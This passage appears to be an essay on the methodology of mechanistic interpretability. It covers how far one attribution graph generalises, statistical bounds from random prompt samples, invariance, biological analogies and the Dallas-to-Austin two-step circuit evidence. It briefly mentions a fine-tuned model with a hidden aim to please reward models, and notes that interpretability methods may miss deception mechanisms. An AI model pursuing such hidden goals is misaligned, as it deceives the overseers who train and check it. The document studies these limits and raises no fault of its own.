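A model's weights stay the same from prompt to prompt, so the parts that helped produce "Austin" are still there when it answers a question about Oakland or writes a poem. Once researchers have confirmed a mechanism on one prompt, they therefore have good reason to accept that it exists in the model and could operate again.

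Because the model uses the same weights on every prompt, if the Texas features are active on another prompt with the same strength and at the same layers, they will make the same direct contribution to features in later layers at that token. Other features may still outweigh this contribution, and the attention heads may carry different information to later tokens.

None of this shows how often the Texas features are active or how often they affect an answer. A model can contain a mechanism that rarely affects its answers, just as a payroll program can contain a rule for 29 February that rarely affects anyone's pay.

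Training favours whatever reduces prediction errors, so it plausibly would not have produced a mechanism that was rarely useful. But a mechanism found in one prompt may have been useful mainly for other kinds of text. Claude 3.5 Haiku's lookup features for adding 6 and 9, for example, are active in journal citations as well as in sums. Someone who found them in a citation would have no basis for estimating how often the model uses them in arithmetic.

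### Random samples

To find out how often a model uses a mechanism, researchers can draw prompts at random from a class and check each one. Suppose that a fraction p of the prompts in the class are exceptions. The chance that n random prompts include no exception is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If this chance is below 5%, the researchers can reject that value of p, because a sample without exceptions would have been unlikely. The highest value they cannot reject is the 95% upper bound on the exception rate. They find it by setting the chance equal to 0.05:

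(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Random prompts, all without exceptions | Upper bound on the exception rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Even if the prompt was drawn at random, one successful graph is therefore compatible with a mechanism that the model uses on only one prompt in twenty. Success on twelve prompts, the number in Anthropic's "during" test, would still be compatible with exceptions on more than a fifth of the prompts in the class.

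The "during" prompts would not support even this bound, because the formula assumes prompts chosen at random and the researchers wrote these themselves. People who write their own examples tend to produce typical ones.

Selection can also happen after a random draw. Suppose researchers draw 48 prompts at random, find only 12 of the graphs readable (roughly the success rate that Lindsey and colleagues report), and see the mechanism in all 12. The bound of 22% then applies only to prompts with readable graphs. The prompts with unreadable graphs could all be exceptions, so the exception rate for the whole class could be as high as about 80%.

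A vague class causes a different problem, because researchers must decide which questions count as "questions about capitals" and how likely each should be to be chosen before they can sample at random. A list of place names gives a village the same chance as Dallas, while a log of users' questions would contain Dallas far more often. The two samples could give quite different results if the model has memorised the answers for famous cities. Even with a well-defined class, researchers can make a general claim look better supported than it is by narrowing the class after they find an exception, since the new class fits every case they have already tested.

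The bound also depends on a strict criterion for what counts as the same mechanism. If a loose way of grouping features would produce a "state" step on 90% of prompts even when the model never used one, twelve successes in a row would happen by chance about 28% of the time (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28).

To guard against false positives, researchers can decide in advance what counts as evidence of the mechanism, then apply that criterion to prompts where the mechanism should be absent. For example, "The football team from Dallas is called the" mentions Dallas but doesn't ask about its state. If the Texas features are just as active on this prompt, their activity on the question about the capital is weak evidence that the model used them to find the answer.

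Large samples used to be impractical because people needed hours to read each graph. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model describe the features and group them into supernodes. This cost about five cents per heavily pruned graph, so 300 such graphs would cost about $15.

Patel and colleagues compared the supernodes their pipeline produced with ones made by people on 15 graphs. Given a description of a supernode, another language model had to pick which of ten features belonged to it. It succeeded 67% of the time with the human groups and 81% of the time with the pipeline's groups when the pipeline grouped only the 50 most influential features, which made its groups about as large as the human ones. But groups that are easy to describe can still miss important structure. When Patel and colleagues applied the pipeline to arithmetic, its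 labels were too coarse to capture the structure that earlier work had found. A large sample that takes little effort to collect may therefore rely on a loose standard for judging whether cases are the same.

### Invariance

A random sample gives a rate but doesn't explain it, and it provides little basis for conclusions about prompts outside the class sampled. Evidence of invariance, the stability under changing conditions that James Woodward values in causal explanations, supports conclusions about cases not yet examined. For example, a spring's pull grows in proportion to how far it is stretched, whether it is in a clock or a kitchen scale, until the stretch is large enough to deform it. An engineer who knows these limits can rely on the spring in a new machine.

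For the Dallas question, the relationship might be that the state represented inside the model determines which capital it names. Researchers could test this by swapping one state's features for another's in different versions of the prompt, such as a rewording, a French translation, or one that begins with a sentence about Ohio.

The method in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* mostly varies a prompt's content, such as the city, and keeps its prepositions, approximate length and answer position. This is a sensible way to find out what a feature responds to, but a feature could pass all of these tests and play no part when someone words the question differently. Comparing circuits for reworded prompts tests whether the feature still plays a part.

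Testing for invariance requires deliberately difficult prompts, which a small random sample might miss. If the swap fails whenever the prompt mentions a second state, the researchers learn something about where the mechanism stops working and can limit their claim accordingly. They still need a random sample to estimate how common such prompts are.

### Case studies in the life sciences

Biologists often draw general conclusions from very few cases. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used the squid's giant axon, an unusually thick nerve fibre, to explain how a nerve impulse arises. Their account became the basis for understanding nerve cells in other animals, including people. Extending it to other animals was reasonable partly because animals inherited the machinery of their nerve cells from common ancestors, and partly because later experiments found similar mechanisms in other species.

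In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that researchers should study complex AI systems as biologists study organisms, by identifying functional parts, locating them and manipulating them systematically. They accept that some methods explain particular outputs well enough, but do not think these explanations usually provide general insight into how a system works as a whole.

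One example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. People could make it classify an apple as a phone by sticking a label with the word "phone" on the apple. Knowing that the label had influenced the answer did not explain why CLIP relied on labels. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that responded to both images and text, which made it easy to predict how the model would treat other labelled objects. That prediction depended on learning how the neurons respond to many inputs, which a record of the apple's classification would not have shown.

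When researchers generalise from one prompt to another, both prompts go to the same model, so the inference has no obvious counterpart to common descent. It is closer to a physiologist's inference from one heartbeat to the next, which works because a healthy heart does much the same thing every time. A language model's behaviour varies more, like that of a whole animal. The same nervous system may make an animal run from a loud noise on one occasion and freeze on another.

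One model sometimes descends from another in a fairly literal sense, because developers often make a new model by fine-tuning an existing one, which means continuing to train from its weights. Lindsey and colleagues studied one such variant, a model with a hidden aim to please reward models. It is reasonable to expect a variant to keep its parent's mechanisms unless the further training changed them, and researchers can check this by repeating the same interventions.

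Separately trained models have no common ancestor in this sense, but they may share an architecture, much of their training text and the task of predicting the next token. Any similarity between them is closer to convergent evolution. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved eyes with lenses separately, and the eyes do much the same job, but their light-sensitive cells face in opposite directions. Similar pressures can therefore be a reason to expect that two systems do the same job, but not that they are built the same way.

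These pressures might favour the two-step method for capitals. A model that predicts text about the United States well has probably learned which state each large city is in and what each state's capital is. By combining these facts, it can avoid storing a separate capital for every city. But it could also have learned shortcuts for cities that often appear in text alongside their state's capital.

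What it would mean for two models to have the "same" mechanism is also unclear. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, borrows an approach from neurophysiology, where researchers generalise about types of cell even though the networks that contain them vary. He suggests that two models' components could correspond in any of five respects:

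- their function;
- their position in the network;
- the stage of training at which they emerge;
- their relations to other components;
- the region of the space of weights or activations that they occupy.

Trott tested two of these respects on attention heads that attend to the previous token. He compared nine training runs of each of four small models, all trained on the same data from different random starting weights. In every run, these heads emerged after roughly 2 billion tokens, somewhat earlier in the larger models. Their positions varied considerably more, so a researcher who had studied one run could have predicted when the heads would appear in another but could not have reliably predicted their positions.

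This was a favourable case, because the models were closely related and the behaviour was simple and useful for predicting text. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, which he considers necessary but not sufficient for establishing what they do. He points out that researchers do not know what a representative sample of less similar models would look like. Until they do, the sampling bound cannot be applied to models, just as it cannot be applied to a vague class of prompts.

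### What the Dallas evidence supports

Besides the path through Texas, Lindsey and colleagues' graph for the Dallas question has a parallel path from the word "capital" to features that promote the names of capitals, and a shortcut straight from Dallas to features for saying "Austin".

Before any intervention, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 98%. When the researchers set the Dallas features to minus twice their original activity, the top answers were "Albany", at 34%, and "Sacramento", at 33%.

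The researchers then took features from similar prompts about Oakland, Savannah, Vancouver, Shanghai and Thessaloniki. On the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated these instead:

| Features activated | Strength | Top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
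| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

This is strong evidence that Texas was a real intermediate step on the original prompt. However, Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the two-step reasoning coexists with the shortcut, and their interventions do not measure how much each contributed. Setting the Texas features to zero, instead of to minus twice their activity, would better test how far the shortcut could produce the answer without them.

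The swaps also support the claim that the model has a reusable mechanism, because the later step produced the right capital for five places not mentioned in the prompt. They are some evidence of invariance too, since the answer changed with the inserted place. But regions that are not US states needed a much stronger intervention, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for these regions may "fit" less naturally into the circuit. The relationship may therefore be less reliable outside the United States.

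The evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku does not establish how the model handles US cities in general, because the researchers chose the prompts and made every swap on the same question. In a larger test on a different model, Gemma-2-2B, Patel and colleagues wrote 100 two-step questions. The intermediate step was a US state in 50 of them, one for each state, and a country in the other 50. Their pipeline found a supernode for the state or country in 97 of the 100 graphs. They read the other three themselves and found suitable features that the pipeline had missed in two of them, but none in the third.

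They also switched these supernodes off, which lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubled their activity, which raised it. Both effects appeared whether the model had originally answered correctly or not. These results make it much more likely that the model uses the intermediate step across the class, but also show that reaching the state or country is not always enough to produce the right capital.

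If the 100 questions had been a random sample, the upper bound on the exception rate would be about 5% with one exception, or about 8% if all three counted as exceptions. But Patel and colleagues constructed the questions. They covered every state but used only one question for each, and the result could be different for less familiar cities.

Their annotator, a language model, also saw the prompt and Gemma's most likely answers when it grouped the features, and it was instructed to keep groups that represent intermediate reasoning steps. It may therefore have been more likely to find a "Texas" group than a person who saw only the features. The interventions only partly address this worry, because suppressing features for the city would also lower the probability of the right capital.

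Neither study shows that the two-step method is the algorithm for naming capitals. The shortcut in Claude 3.5 Haiku is evidence against that claim, unless the algorithm includes the shortcut and a rule for combining the two routes. Lindsey and colleagues also cite earlier research on other questions that require two facts, which found that explicit two-step recall is not always present and does not explain all of the relevant behaviour.

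The claim about other models has some support. Arora and colleagues report that researchers found very similar two-step circuits in Claude Haiku, another closed model and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and Gemma-2-2B is now another example. The Llama study used the model's own neurons and the Claude study used transcoder features, so the shared pattern is unlikely to be an artefact of one tool. But researchers tested these models because they were available and because the Dallas question had become a standard example. The results therefore show that several models go from the city to the state and then to the capital, but not how common this is among language models or whether the components involved are arranged alike.

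### Whether exploratory work needs such standards

These standards might seem too strict for a young field. Lindsey and colleagues call interpretability "pre-paradigmatic", meaning researchers are still looking for the right concepts, and they compare their method to a microscope. Descriptive work preceded many conceptual advances in biology, and they expect the same here. They also think finding the right hypothesis will often be harder than testing it, especially as models become more capable. If researchers had to trace 300 random prompts before publishing anything, they would spend much of their time measuring how often mechanisms occur before they knew how to describe them.

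Exploration can produce interesting hypotheses. Patel and colleagues searched 1,000 Wikipedia passages by having a language model rate the annotated graphs for interest. They read the ten rated highest and found two that seemed worth presenting. In one, Gemma-2-2B continued the passage "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". The passage does not mention water, yet many active features related to rivers, and with further sampling the model wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". Patel and colleagues suggest that the model was planning ahead. Because the search was designed to find unusual graphs, it can't be used to estimate how often such planning happens.

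These standards apply to conclusions and leave researchers free to explore. Researchers who find one striking graph and confirm it with interventions can publish it as evidence that the mechanism exists, without a random sample. They need a sample or tests of invariance to claim that the model generally, rather than sometimes, plans its sentences or answers questions in two steps.

Some of the conclusions that matter most for safety are general. Showing that a model has no mechanism for deceiving its users, for instance, requires a claim about every prompt it might receive. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that if their current methods found no problems in a model, this would probably justify only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that it is dangerous, because there is a significant chance the methods would have missed a problem.
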